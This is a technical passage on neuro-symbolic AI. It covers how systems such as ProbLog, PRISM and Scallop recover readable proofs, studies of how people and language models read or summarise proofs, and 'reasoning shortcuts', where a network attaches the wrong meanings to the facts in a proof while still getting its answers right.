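To save time, Dolphin adds the products and caps the total at 1 instead of building an exact circuit. The sum of 1.22 becomes 1, so Dolphin treats the path as certain, while Scallop computes 0.86 from the same two explanations. Naik and colleagues acknowledge the double counting but expect it to make little difference in most cases, and the two systems reach similar accuracy.

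Their tests also show that keeping only one explanation can greatly reduce accuracy. On handwritten formulas of up to 19 symbols, accuracy was 8.94% with k = 1 and 99.15% with k = 3. Biberstein and colleagues also test Lobster on handwritten formulas with k = 1, but they compare only running times. On the largest Pathfinder images, by contrast, accuracy stayed between 80.9% and 82.4% for every k from 1 to 7.

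The method fails on sums of 15 digits. A total of 67 can arise in roughly 36 trillion ways, and keeping up to seven of them gave an accuracy of about 10%. Dolphin can instead use plain probabilities as tags, multiplying them for "and" and adding them for "or". Averaged over sums of 5, 10 and 15 digits, this setting was 72 percentage points more accurate than top-k proofs. It keeps no explanations, so a developer who chooses it does not get the list of digits behind each answer.

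Dolphin also lets programmers use any Python function in place of rules. The formula program, for example, passes the recognised symbols to Python's built-in evaluator. The retained explanation lists those symbols, which a person can compare with the images, but not the steps Python used to calculate the result.

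## Recovering a readable proof, and what people do with it

Most of the computations described so far output a number. To explain that number to a person, a developer has to recover a proof from the computation, and usually has to choose one among many. How hard this is depends on what the system stored while computing.

### The best proof in an explanation graph

PRISM's explanation graph already contains every proof, so the only task is to choose. The usual choice is the Viterbi explanation, the single most probable explanation of a query. Sato and Kubota compute it in the same way as the probability, from the bottom of the graph upward, but take the largest alternative for each conclusion instead of the sum. The system also notes which alternative was the largest. For the random walk from a to c, this gives

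```
best(reach(c)) = 1
best(reach(b)) = 0.7 × 1 = 0.7               note: msw(b,c)
best(reach(a)) = max(0.4 × 1, 0.6 × 0.7)
               = max(0.4, 0.42) = 0.42       note: msw(a,b), reach(b)
```

Following the notes down from `reach(a)` gives the proof, in which the walker goes to b and then to c. Finding the proof takes time proportional to the size of the graph, as does computing the probability. The alternatives don't have to be mutually exclusive, because the method never adds their probabilities.

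The walker reaches c with probability 0.82, so this proof accounts for only 51% of the total. The direct move to c accounts for the rest, but a reader who sees only the most probable proof can't tell that it exists. A small change in the probabilities can also change which proof the reader sees. If the roll at a gave b a probability of 0.58 instead of 0.6, the total would rise only from 0.82 to 0.826, but the direct move would become the most probable proof, at 0.42 compared with 0.406.

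When a query has more proofs, the most probable one can account for much less of the total probability. The two-state hidden Markov model had over two million explanations for a string of 20 letters, and the best of them may contribute only a tiny fraction of the total. PRISM computes both the best explanation's probability and the total from the same graph, so a developer can show the proof's share alongside the proof with little extra computation.

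Training affects that share too. In Viterbi training, PRISM finds the most probable explanation of each observation, sets the probabilities to fit those explanations, and repeats until the explanations stop changing. Suppose the data record only that many walkers reached c. Viterbi training credits every walk to the route through b and raises the probability of going from a to b almost to 1. PRISM's standard method would set it to 0.51. After Viterbi training, the displayed proof would seem to account for nearly all the probability of reaching c, although nobody observed which route any walker took.

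### The best proof in ProbLog

ProbLog can find its most probable proof without collecting all the others. The probability of a proof is the product of the probabilities of its facts, so it can only fall as the proof grows. Kimmig and colleagues therefore drop a partial proof as soon as its product is below that of the best complete proof found so far. On the route program, the search goes like this:

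```
edge(a,c)                  0.5     complete, best so far
edge(a,b), ...             0.9     continue
edge(a,b), edge(b,c)       0.72    complete, new best
edge(a,c), path(c,c)       0.5     below 0.72, drop
```

The best proof has probability 0.72, while the probability that some path exists is 0.86. In an example from Kimmig and colleagues, the two numbers are closer, 0.9 and 0.94, because one direct edge accounts for most of the probability that a path exists.

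Like any explanation, the result leaves out the rules and intermediate conclusions. It also leaves out the branches that the search gave up. The search dropped the last branch in the trace for being improbable, though that branch could never have succeeded anyway, since no edge leaves c. Neither reason appears in the output. Negation doesn't fit this format. Kimmig and colleagues define explanations for rules without "not", where a missing fact can never help to prove anything. The conclusion that c is cut off from a depends entirely on missing edges, which a list of present edges can't express.

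The most probable complete combination of present and absent facts does record which facts are absent, but it lists every fact in the program, even those that don't affect the conclusion. In the route program, two combinations tie for most probable, one with the direct edge and one without.

The computer scientist Germán Vidal has proposed presenting explanations as small programs. For the route through b, such a program could look like this:

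```
0.9 :: edge(a,b).
0.8 :: edge(b,c).
path(b,c) :- edge(b,c).
path(a,c) :- edge(a,b), path(b,c).
```

This restores the rules with their variables filled in, and a reader can run the program to confirm that the conclusion follows. It still omits the direct road and the failed branches.

### Reading a proof back from a matrix or a tag

A matrix method leaves only a 1 in the path matrix for the pair (a,c). To find out where it came from, a developer can look for an intermediate place that has an edge from a and a path to c. That means comparing a row of the edge matrix with a column of the path matrix:

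```
               a  b  c
edge from a    0  1  1
path to c      1  1  0
both           0  1  0
```

Only b qualifies, so `path(a,c)` follows from `edge(a,b)` and `path(b,c)`. The same search on `path(b,c)` finds the edge from b to c, which completes the proof. The edge matrix also has a 1 for (a,c), which gives the direct proof. Each step takes one comparison per place, so explaining a single conclusion takes little computation even when the matrix is large.

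Loops in the graph can make the explanation circular. If an edge also runs from b to a, the search may explain `path(a,c)` by `path(b,c)`, and then `path(b,c)` by `path(a,c)`. The developer can prevent this by saving the round in which each entry first appeared and accepting only intermediate conclusions from earlier rounds. But `path(a,c)` and `path(b,c)` both appear in the first round, so this rule leaves only the direct proof and excludes the one through b. Sato's matrix inversion has no rounds to save, so a developer would have to search the edges separately.

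Ordinary Datalog systems trace conclusions back through their rules in much the same way. Méndez, Gerlach and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating a Visual Query Tracer and Builder for Learning Declarative Logic Programming* that Nemo, a Datalog system from Dresden, can also work from a pattern. The user specifies the shape of a proof, such as three edges in a row, and Nemo fills it with the facts from every proof that contains that shape. The user can then examine many proofs together, whereas the Viterbi explanation is always a single proof.

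In Scallop, the stored tag already lists the facts used in the best few proofs. Running Prolog on only the two edges through b rebuilds that tree, including the rules and `path(b,c)`. If the rules allow several trees over the same facts, Prolog returns the first one it finds, which may not be the derivation Scallop used.

### Scoring proofs without readers

Systems that predict missing facts in knowledge graphs can also produce proofs. In *Interpretable Link Prediction via Neural-Symbolic Reasoning*, Castellano Ontiveros, Mobaraki and colleagues (2026) start with scores from ComplEx, an embedding model related to DistMult, and apply rules to them for several rounds. When several rules support a conclusion, the researchers keep only the highest result, whereas earlier systems of this type blended the results of all the rules. Every score therefore leads back to one rule and the facts it used,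 and from there to a proof tree. The leaves of the tree have ComplEx scores, which the proof doesn't explain.

They evaluate the system with three measures. Ranking accuracy is the mean reciprocal rank used in the T-PRISM experiment. Coverage is the share of test questions whose correct answer the rules can prove. Coherence is the share of questions for which the system and ComplEx rank the same answer first. The table shows the results for the version with fixed rules.

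| Dataset | Rules | Coverage | Accuracy: ComplEx | Accuracy: with rules | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, medium | 2 | 1.0 | 0.976 | 0.969 | 0.94 |
| Countries, hard | 3 | 1.0 | 0.866 | 0.983 | 0.80 |
| Family relations | 48 | 0.77 | 0.787 | 0.764 | 0.65 |
| WN18RR (word meanings) | 28 | 0.40 | 0.384 | 0.382 | 0.37 |

Coherence is a poor measure of a proof's quality. On the hard version of Countries, the rules correct many of ComplEx's mistakes, and each correction lowers coherence. Coverage is more useful because it shows how often a user will get a proof. On the family data, the system ranks the right answer first for every question its rules can prove, so nearly all its errors come from questions without a proof.

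None of the three measures checks whether the rules make sense. One of the published proofs concludes that the United States is in the Americas because it borders Canada, and Canada is in the Americas. The proof uses the rule that a country lies in the same region as its neighbour, which would also place Panama in South America because Panama borders Colombia. The proof counts as a success on every measure because its conclusion is true.

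AnyBURL, a system that mines rules automatically, reaches an accuracy of about 0.47 on WN18RR using more than 75,000 rules. Castellano Ontiveros and colleagues argue that proofs from their 28 rules are easier to understand. That is plausible, but they didn't test it on readers.

### Students and logicians reading proofs

Studies in neighbouring fields have tested proofs on people, but none of those described here used a program compiled to tensors. The closest is Méndez and colleagues' interview study of Nemo's tracer, which used plain Datalog without learned weights or neural networks.

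The tracer draws a proof as a tree of rules and facts that the user can expand, search and edit. Méndez and colleagues interviewed 14 students, only two of whom called themselves experts in Nemo. Each student received a faulty program about the cheapest routes through a network, without being told its purpose. Over seven tasks, they repaired the program, used traces to work out what it did, and searched for routes of a given cost or length. The network grew from 10 places to 500.

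Every student finished every task, and the sessions took 77 minutes on average. Students rated how hard each task was with the tools and how hard they imagined it would be without them, and the ratings differed by at least 2.5 points on a seven-point scale. Nobody did the tasks without the tools, so the ratings show that students liked the tools but not that the tools helped. The interviewers also gave hints on request, and less experienced students understood the program only after receiving some. One student said of the larger networks that the tracer "doesn't scale very well" but was still much better than Nemo alone.

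Other studies concern description logics, which are languages for defining classes and their relations, such as the statement that every sebaceous gland is a holocrine gland. Medical and biological databases use them widely. Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues built Evee, a set of tools that generate proofs in these logics, and Evonne, a web application that displays them (*On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies*, 2022). Evee can select the proof with the fewest statements or levels instead of the most probable one. In the random walk, these criteria would favour the direct move to c, although the route through b is more probable.

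Evee can also produce proofs at different levels of detail. An elimination proof removes one or more class names per step and hides the smaller inferences needed to do so. Detailed proofs were on average 90% longer, and their steps 10% simpler. Alrabbaa and colleagues interviewed ten people who often work with description logics and asked them to compare pairs of proofs:

- Six found an elimination proof easier than a detailed one, one preferred the detailed proof, and three saw no difference.
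- On another problem, seven found the steps of a longer proof easier to follow than those of a compact elimination proof.
- All ten preferred a proof optimised for size to the output of an existing tool.

The interviewees disagreed on whether a long proof with simple steps is better than a short one with hard steps. Some said readers get used to hard steps, and others valued the overview that a short proof gives. The interviews recorded preferences and did not test whether anyone understood a proof correctly.

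Later experiments did test understanding. *In the Heart of the Beholder* (Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether people who know a subject need to see less of a proof. Each of the 95 participants saw two proofs in Evonne, one about magical artefacts and one about science fiction. Before one of them, each participant watched a video that explained the background to about half the steps. The proofs started collapsed, and participants clicked to open the steps they needed.

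The video made no significant difference to the number of clicks, the time taken or the perceived difficulty. Follow-up interviews with seven people trained in logic suggest that the experiment was a weak test. Participants could pass the comprehension questions by following the wording without looking at the proof. Some opened steps they already knew because they doubted the video. The instructions also conflicted, asking people to study the proof but to open it only where necessary.

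Borgwardt and colleagues also studied how to explain why a conclusion does not follow, which ordinary proofs can't do. A counterexample describes a situation where everything in the program is true and the expected conclusion is false. Abduction lists statements that would make the conclusion follow if added. Among 63 students, the average score out of 24 was 21.5 with counterexamples, 20.8 with abduction results, and 21.2 with no explanation. The differences were not significant, and the tasks were so easy that there was little room to improve. In separate interviews with 18 regular users of an editor for such databases, 16 preferred abduction to no help, and 15 preferred counterexamples to no help.

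Their earlier studies found that people prefer short proofs to long ones and trees to text, especially people who are good at logic. This supports drawing proofs as trees, but only as a matter of preference. When they tested for better performance, they mostly found no clear effect.

### Putting proofs into words

Most people affected by a prediction will never read a proof tree, but a language model can turn the tree into ordinary sentences. The reasoning is already complete, so the model only has to choose what matters and state it correctly. *ProofTeller* (Jobanputra, Kovtunova and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on this task, using 150 proofs about cells, recipes and drones. The models had to select up to three key steps, summarise the proof, and write a short message for a particular reader, such as a drone pilot. Two graduate students did the same tasks for comparison.

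The students chose steps from all over the proof, on average about 40% of the way from the conclusion to the deepest facts. Most of the models chose steps close to the conclusion. In one drone proof, the last steps only convert a warning into a warning level of 5, while the damaged rotor and the imbalance appear deeper in the proof. The human message warned the pilot that a propeller had detached and the drone was unbalanced. One model's message reported a warning of damage and a level 5 alert but didn't give the cause.

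Five people then rated, on a five-point scale, texts written by four models and by the students. The students' texts scored 4.96 for faithfulness to the proof, and the models' scored between 3.67 and 4.44. Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly misstated correct proofs, calling two classes equivalent when the proof showed only that one was part of the other. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well make fewer such errors.

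In a 2026 extended abstract with the same title, Jobanputra and colleagues examined whether a model needs the whole proof. They compared messages based on full proofs with messages based on justifications. A justification is a minimal set of statements from which the conclusion follows. It resembles an explanation in ProbLog, except that it also includes the general rules. Seven experts judged 40 pairs of messages in each subject:

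| Subject | Proof better | Justification better | Tie or no majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 17.5% | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Recipes | 20.0% | 17.5% | 62.5% |
| Drones | 82.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% |

For drones, the intermediate conclusions in the proof helped the models report a risk of collision with a rock, while messages based on the justification gave details such as the rock's coordinates. For cells, the same tendency to generalise was a drawback. One message based on a proof called a cell line a "cancer model", while the message based on the justification named the specific cancer, glioblastoma. In a complex domain, a developer who has only a list of facts from a top-k tag may therefore benefit from rebuilding the proof tree before asking a language model for a summary.

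These ratings measure the quality of a text, not what people learn from it. *LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Suffice for Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) tested learning directly. Donald Michie proposed the "ultra-strong" standard in 1988. It requires a learning system to teach people what it has learned, so that they perform better than they would by studying examples alone.

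One system learned a Prolog program for finding a fault in an electrical circuit. The program chooses the test that splits the possible fault locations most evenly, so that either result rules out about half of them. Language models explained the program in plain English, other language models scored the explanations, and human experts made the final selection from the top-scoring quarter. Some high-scoring explanations made the critical error of ignoring the circuit's structure, and the experts had to filter them out.

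Ai and colleagues then divided 144 people into three groups. Everyone practised on circuits and received feedback. One group had no further help, another read the language models' explanations, and the third read short explanations written by experts. All three groups then chose tests for new circuits, for blocked water pipes and for finding a number in an ordered list. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three tasks.

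Ai and colleagues also analysed the 56 people who had done best on their first problem. Among them, those who read the experts' explanations did about one standard deviation better on circuits than those without explanations. The language models' explanations gave no such advantage. This result is tentative because the researchers split the participants in several ways after the main analysis had found nothing. They suggest that the longer texts may have overloaded readers.

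The language models' scores were a poor guide to what helps people. The models scored the new explanations above hand-written ones that had improved people's performance in two earlier studies on other tasks. The experiment tested explanations of a general strategy, so it does not show whether a sentence about one proof would help someone judge one prediction.

### Finding mistakes in six formats

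A reader who checks a prediction has to notice when something is wrong. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) measured how well people do this with text that GPT-5 wrote while solving arithmetic, factual and logical problems. This text is not a formal proof and may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

Lim and colleagues presented solutions in six formats to 50 people recruited in university classes. They chose only problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in all six formats, and inserted a single error in some of the solutions. Each participant saw one problem in every format, with and without errors, and had to say which step was wrong, if any. A false alarm is a report of an error in a correct solution.

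| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Ordered subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Majority of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |

The remaining participants saw no difference. The most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, was among the worst for finding errors. Plain steps did best on both measures. Participants most often named ordered subproblems as the format that made errors easiest to locate. They located most of the errors in it but also raised more false alarms than with any other format.

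The differences are less certain than they look. Each format received at most 50 judgments, split between correct and faulty solutions, so 19.2% is five false alarms and 7.7% is two or three. The tests also differed between formats. Lim and colleagues planted errors in the factual problems for only the subproblems and the template, so the template's low score may be partly due to harder problems.

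A proof tree is most like the format with ordered subproblems, since each rule breaks a conclusion into smaller ones. The participants were largely looking for steps in GPT-5's text that didn't follow from the previous ones. But in a proof from a working logic system every step follows, so a reader has to look for a false fact at a leaf, or for a bad rule like the one that puts Panama in South America. Finding those takes knowledge of the subject, so a clearer layout may not help much.

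## When the facts in a proof do not mean what their names say

A false fact at a leaf can be an isolated mistake, such as a network misreading one blurred image. It can also be systematic, because training has attached the fact's name to the wrong thing. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, illustrate this with a self-driving car. A network looks at the camera image and predicts the facts `red_light` and `pedestrian`, and two rules do the rest:

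```
stop :- red_light.
stop :- pedestrian.
```

The training images carry the labels "stop" and "go", with no labels for the two facts. Suppose the network learns to predict `red_light` whenever it sees a red light or a pedestrian. For an image with a pedestrian and no traffic light, the system then produces this proof:

```
stop                 red-light rule
    red_light        predicted by the network
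```

There is no red light, but the car is right to stop, and that conclusion follows by a correct rule from the fact "red light". This is a reasoning shortcut, a correct answer derived by correct rules from a fact that the network has learned to mean something else.

In an ordinary logic program, a programmer writes the facts, so their names match their meanings. Here the network supplies the facts, and it is trained only on the final decision. Since both facts lead to stopping, the network can confuse them without making a wrong decision on any training image.

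The confusion does no harm if people use only the decisions, but it matters when someone reads the proof or reuses the network with other rules. Marconato and colleagues imagine an added rule that lets a vehicle proceed in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the road. When there is a pedestrian, the network outputs a red light and no pedestrian, so the system concludes that the vehicle may drive on.

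Researchers noticed such failures in early work on DeepProbLog and similar systems. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account. Nobody has a good estimate of how common they are in real applications, but they appear readily on benchmarks.

### Sixteen ways to read four digits

A small version of the digit addition task shows how many wrong meanings can fit the same data. It uses only the digits 0 to 3, and the training set contains only two kinds of pair: a 0 with a 3, and a 1 with a 2. Both have the sum 3. One network reads each image separately. To keep the count simple, assume that it gives every image of the same digit the same reading, and write r(0) for its reading of a 0. All the sums come out right if

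```
r(0) + r(3) = 3        4 solutions: 0+3, 1+2, 2+1, 3+0
r(1) + r(2) = 3        4 solutions
```

The two equations have no digit in common, so any solution of one goes with any solution of the other. That makes 4 × 4 = 16 readings that fit the labels perfectly, and only one of them is the intended one. Here are three of the sixteen:

| True digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reading | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
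| Two digits swapped | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Digits merged | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

With the swapped reading, the proof for a 0 and a 3 looks like this:

```
addition(img1,img2,3)
    digit(img1,3)          the image shows a 0
    digit(img2,0)          the image shows a 3
```

A person will see at once that both leaves are wrong by comparing them with the images, but not from the proof and the correct answer alone. The error also shows up on new pairs, such as a 0 and a 1, for which the system returns 3 + 1 = 4.

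If different digits must get different readings, eight of the sixteen remain. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) use this example and list all eight in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*.

New kinds of pair help more. Without the requirement that readings differ, adding a pair of zeros with sum 0 forces r(0) = 0, and therefore r(3) = 3. That leaves four readings. Adding a 0 and a 1 with sum 1 then forces r(1) = 1 and r(2) = 2, which leaves only the intended reading. Both pairs are necessary. Without the pair of zeros, the network could still read 0, 1, 2, 3 as 1, 0, 3, 2. Even a million more images of the original two pairs would not rule out any readings, because they add no new equation.

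### Why correct answers do not fix the meanings

The general condition has the same form. Let g be the true facts behind an input, r(g) the network's reading of them, and β(g) the answer that the rules derive from g. A network fits the training data perfectly if

```
β(r(g)) = β(g)        for every combination g in the training data
```

When the rules give the same answer for several combinations of facts, a network can replace one combination with another without losing accuracy. Even unlimited data of the same kind could not then single out the intended meanings, so they are not identifiable. The number of shortcuts is the number of readings that give the correct answers, minus one for the intended reading. Marconato and colleagues derive this count, which depends on four factors, assuming that the image determines the true facts and that the facts determine the answer.

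The rules can let a network make correct decisions while misreading the facts. The two driving facts have four combinations, three of which lead to stopping. A network that mistakes one of these three for another still stops, so 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 readings make every decision correctly. One of them reads the facts correctly, and the other 26 are shortcuts, which remain possible even if the training data contain all four combinations. A task with a different answer for every combination would have no shortcuts.

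**The data.** Each new combination of facts adds a condition, as the pairs (0,0) and (0,1) did.

Having the network read each image separately rules out many shortcuts. A network that sees both images together could read the same 0 differently depending on the digit next to it. On the four kinds of pair that left a network reading the images separately with one option, it would have 4 × 4 × 1 × 2 = 32 options. Separating two images of digits is easy, but in a street scene a developer would first have to isolate the pedestrians and the traffic lights, which takes hand-drawn boxes or another network that makes its own mistakes.

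**The loss.** Extra terms in the loss can penalise some wrong readings that still get every answer right. For example, a second network can be trained to redraw each image from its predicted digit. It will fail if a 0 and a 1 have the same reading, so this term removes the eight readings that merge digits but leaves those that swap them.

The count covers only networks that commit to one reading, but a network could also spread its probability over several. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, showed that for systems such as DeepProbLog, if no shortcuts that commit to one reading remain, every network that fits the data perfectly has the intended meanings.

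Yang, Wei and colleagues proved in 2024 that a network can have no error on the answers and an arbitrarily large error on the facts. They measure the error on the facts by the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the true facts, and that probability can be arbitrarily close to zero. This can happen when the answers rule out too few combinations on average. In the four-digit task, which has 16 pairs of readings, an average below 15 is too few, and the sum 3 rules out only 12.

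That theorem assumes a network that can learn any reading. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth proved a positive result in 2023 for a single network that reads each part of the input separately. Their result requires that when every part has the same value, the rules give a different answer for each value. Addition meets this condition, since 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 all differ. Testing whether two bits differ does not, because two zeros give the same answer as two ones, so a network can read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 without changing any answer.

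Under this condition, a small error on the answers guarantees a small error on the facts, but the guarantee is weak. For two images, the error on the facts can be as large as the square root of the error on the answers, up to a constant, so a 1% error on the answers allows an error of about 10% on the facts. The square root appears because a wrong answer is certain only if both images show the same digit and the network makes the same mistake on both. The guarantee therefore cannot cover the four-digit training set, whose pairs never show the same digit twice, even though addition meets the condition.

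### Counting shortcuts before training

The count depends only on the rules, the data and the kind of network, so developers can estimate it before training. The countrss tool writes the conditions as one logical formula and estimates how many solutions it has. It comes with rsbench, a set of benchmark tasks for studying shortcuts.

Takemura and colleagues instead use a logic solver to search for readings other than the intended one. Finding one proves that a shortcut exists, and the result is quick to check. Proving that none exists may require an exhaustive search, and the problem is coNP-complete, so no fast method is likely to work in every case. Simple tests can also mislead. Suppose three outputs must each be one higher than the last, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two values breaks this rule, so a test that tries only swaps would find no shortcut, but shifting all three values gives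 (1,2,0) and (2,0,1), which both satisfy the rule.

When the search finds a shortcut, a repair procedure fixes the meaning of one output on which the shortcut is wrong, then searches again. The table shows the results on eight rsbench tasks. Takemura and colleagues stopped each search at 10,000 shortcuts, and every search took about half a second or less.

| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts | Outputs fixed to remove them |
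|---|---|---|---|
| Do two bits differ? | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Sums of digits 0 to 4, four pairs | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Sums of even and odd digits | 10 | 35 | 2 |
| Small equations | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Kandinsky (patterns of shapes) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 8 |
| CLE4EVR (rendered objects) | 8 | 10,000 or more | about 7, chosen at random |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 21 |
| SDD-OIA (simulated driving) | 21 | 10,000 or more | no success |

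For the digit tasks, fixing one or two well-chosen facts determines what all the others mean. For the driving task, the procedure succeeded only after fixing all 21 outputs, which is no less work than specifying every meaning by hand. On CLE4EVR, the standard procedure failed, while random choices worked in 80% of runs. The four large counts are partly due to limited data, since Takemura and colleagues represented each of those tasks by two to eight made-up examples. A full training set would rule out more interpretations.

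They also studied when shortcuts are renamings of one another, because fixing one output may then remove many shortcuts at once. Their definition applies the same renaming to every output. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, objects that this suits digits but not CLE4EVR, where one output is a colour and another a size. A developer could pad the lists of values to the same length, but the analysis then fails to explain 90.91% of the pairs of solutions, and the result changes with the order of the attributes in a configuration file. Allowing each output its own renaming explains every pair.

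### Testing a trained network

A network may not learn a shortcut even when the task allows one. The most direct test is to label the facts in some images by hand and compare the labels with the network's predictions. Researchers report the share of facts predicted correctly, or the F1 score, which combines the share of a fact's predictions that are correct with the share of its true occurrences that the network finds. They also report collapse, the share of possible values that the network never predicts. In the four-digit example, the merged reading uses only 1 and 2, so its collapse is 50%. The swapped reading gets two digits wrong but still uses all four, so its collapse is zero.

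Without labelled facts, a developer can train several networks and compare their readings. If the networks all get the answers right but their readings differ, that is strong evidence of a shortcut. Matching readings are weaker evidence against one, because training may favour the same wrong reading every time.

Xu's experiments show that training does have such biases. In ten training runs on arithmetic with handwritten digits, Xu found 94 cases in which a correct answer rested on a misread digit. In every case, the answer was a product equal to zero. If one factor is zero, the other can be anything, so the answer gives the network no information about it. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the role of zero, all the cases involved 7 instead. Ordinary misreadings at the networks' own error rates would have produced about 6.2 such cases per run. Xu observed 9.4, so roughly two thirds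 may be chance errors that the rule hid. Either way, a reader of these proofs should be most suspicious of a fact whose value makes no difference to the answer.

### Labels, extra tasks and stricter rules

One remedy is to label the facts themselves. In the four-digit task, labels for the 0 and the 1 are enough, because the sums then determine the 2 and the 3. Takemura and colleagues show that one label cannot distinguish all eight one-to-one readings, because a label has only four possible values. In the worst case, developers would have to label every combination of facts, and the driving benchmark has over a million combinations of its 20 independent yes-or-no facts. Marconato and colleagues report that labeling the facts removed the shortcuts on the digit, Kandinsky and Clevr benchmarks but not on the driving one.

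Developers can get the labels from a large vision model, but its errors then enter the training data. Marconato and colleagues cite 2025 studies of such errors, and newer models may well make fewer.

The most useful labels for someone reading a proof are those that developers keep out of training. Developers can use them to measure how reliable each name is, for example by computing the share of `red_light` predictions for which the image shows a red light. That number can appear next to the leaf in the proof.

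A second task can also narrow the meanings. Suppose the four-digit system has to predict the product of each pair as well as the sum. The pair (0,3) can then be read only as (0,3) or (3,0), and the pair (1,2) only as (1,2) or (2,1), so four of the original sixteen readings remain. Four also remain if the system predicts whether the left digit is larger than the right one instead of the product. Predicting the sum, the product and the comparison leaves only the intended reading.

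In a similar example with the pairs (4,5) and (3,2), Marconato and colleagues mistakenly state that sum and product together are enough to identify the digits. Swapping 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 leaves both sums and both products unchanged. Such mistakes are easy to make by hand, which is a good reason to run a counting tool on any proposed set of tasks.

Extra tasks require extra labels for every example, and a suitable second task may not exist. Sometimes a stricter rule works instead. If the rules forbid a red and a green light at the same time, a network can no longer report a pedestrian as a red light when the image also shows a green one, provided that the data include such images. But nobody can make the rules of addition stricter without changing what addition is. Either remedy leaves the proof looking the same, but gives the reader a reason to trust the names if someone has done the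 count.

Some methods supply concept labels less obviously. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) encodes rules as a matrix in which each entry refers to one particular atom, and reports far fewer shortcuts than with earlier systems. In its main digit example, however, the rule for the sum 5 requires the network to read a 2 and a 3, in that order. The training data contain no other pair with that sum, so the rule gives the network the label of each digit. Some of the improvement may come from these labels rather than from the matrix method.

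Once a network has learned the wrong meanings, developers can try to rename its outputs. Exchanging the names 0 and 3 corrects every proof under the swapped reading. Renaming cannot fix the merged reading, because the network gives the same output for a 0 and a 1.

### One labelled example per concept

Prototypes make a few labels go further. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use a network that turns each image into an embedding. The average embedding of the labelled images of a concept is that concept's prototype. The closer a new image is to a prototype, the higher the probability of that concept. If the squared distance is 1 to the prototype for red and 3 to the one for blue, and there are no other colours, the probability of red is

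```
e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻³)  ≈  0.88
```

The network is still trained on the answers, but each adjustment now also depends on how close the image is to each prototype. An ordinary network has no prototypes, and in the experiments its concept predictions became unstable on digits and worsened on driving scenes as the amount of data without concept labels grew.

The table gives F1 scores for the concepts when DeepProbLog does the reasoning. The digit task uses a restricted set of even and odd pairs, and the shape task asks about patterns of coloured shapes. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled one image per concept for these two tasks, and 126 images with 21 facts each for the driving task.

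| Task | No concept labels | Labels, ordinary network | Labels, prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 4% | 55% | 96% |
| Shapes | 25% | 91% | 94% |
| Driving | 8% | 5% | 16% |

The ordinary network in the middle column trained first on the labelled images, and for digits and shapes it also had more than 150 altered copies of them. On shapes it did nearly as well as the prototypes, so most of the rise from 25% to 94% comes from having labels at all. On digits, the prototypes make a large difference.

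The driving result is weak. With an F1 score of 16%, most of the facts in a proof would still be unreliable, and the scores varied so much between runs (by about 15 percentage points) that the gain over 8% may be chance. However, collapse fell clearly, from 82% to 35%.

The theory behind the method assumes that all images of a concept lie closest to the same prototype. Under that assumption, one labelled example per concept leaves no more shortcuts than labelling every occurrence of those concepts. Handwritten digits and plain shapes nearly satisfy it. A street scene contains many things at once, and its concepts are much harder to separate. Every concept also needs an example. On the shape task, the score fell from 94% to 65% when one concept had no label and to 42% when two had none.

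With prototypes, a developer can show the labelled example next to the leaf, so the reader sees what the system counts as red and can compare it with the new image. But the system still calculates the distance between the two from unreadable embeddings.

### Spreading predictions and flagging doubtful facts

The easiest remedy is to add an entropy term to the loss, which requires no labels. Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over the options, so the term rewards a network for using all its concepts across a batch of images. In the four-digit task, this penalizes the eight merged readings, which use only two digits each. It does not affect the choice among the eight one-to-one readings, so a swapped digit can still appear in a proof with full confidence.

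On the even-and-odd digit task, Andolfi and Giunchiglia got a concept F1 of 1% using an entropy term with DeepProbLog. Redrawing the images gave 7%, and labelling every 4 and 9 gave 1%. Combining the entropy term with the labels gave 96%, as good as prototypes. The same combination reached only 31% with semantic loss, another reasoning method, so developers cannot rely on the combination.

When shortcuts remain, a system can at least indicate which facts are in doubt. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes the ideal as equal probability for all the concepts that the data cannot tell apart. Suppose the four-digit training set includes the pair (0,0), so that four readings remain. Averaging them gives

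| Image | Reads 0 | Reads 1 | Reads 2 | Reads 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A reader could now trust a leaf about a 0 or a 3 and distrust one about a 1 or a 2, even though the system assigns full confidence to the sum in every case.

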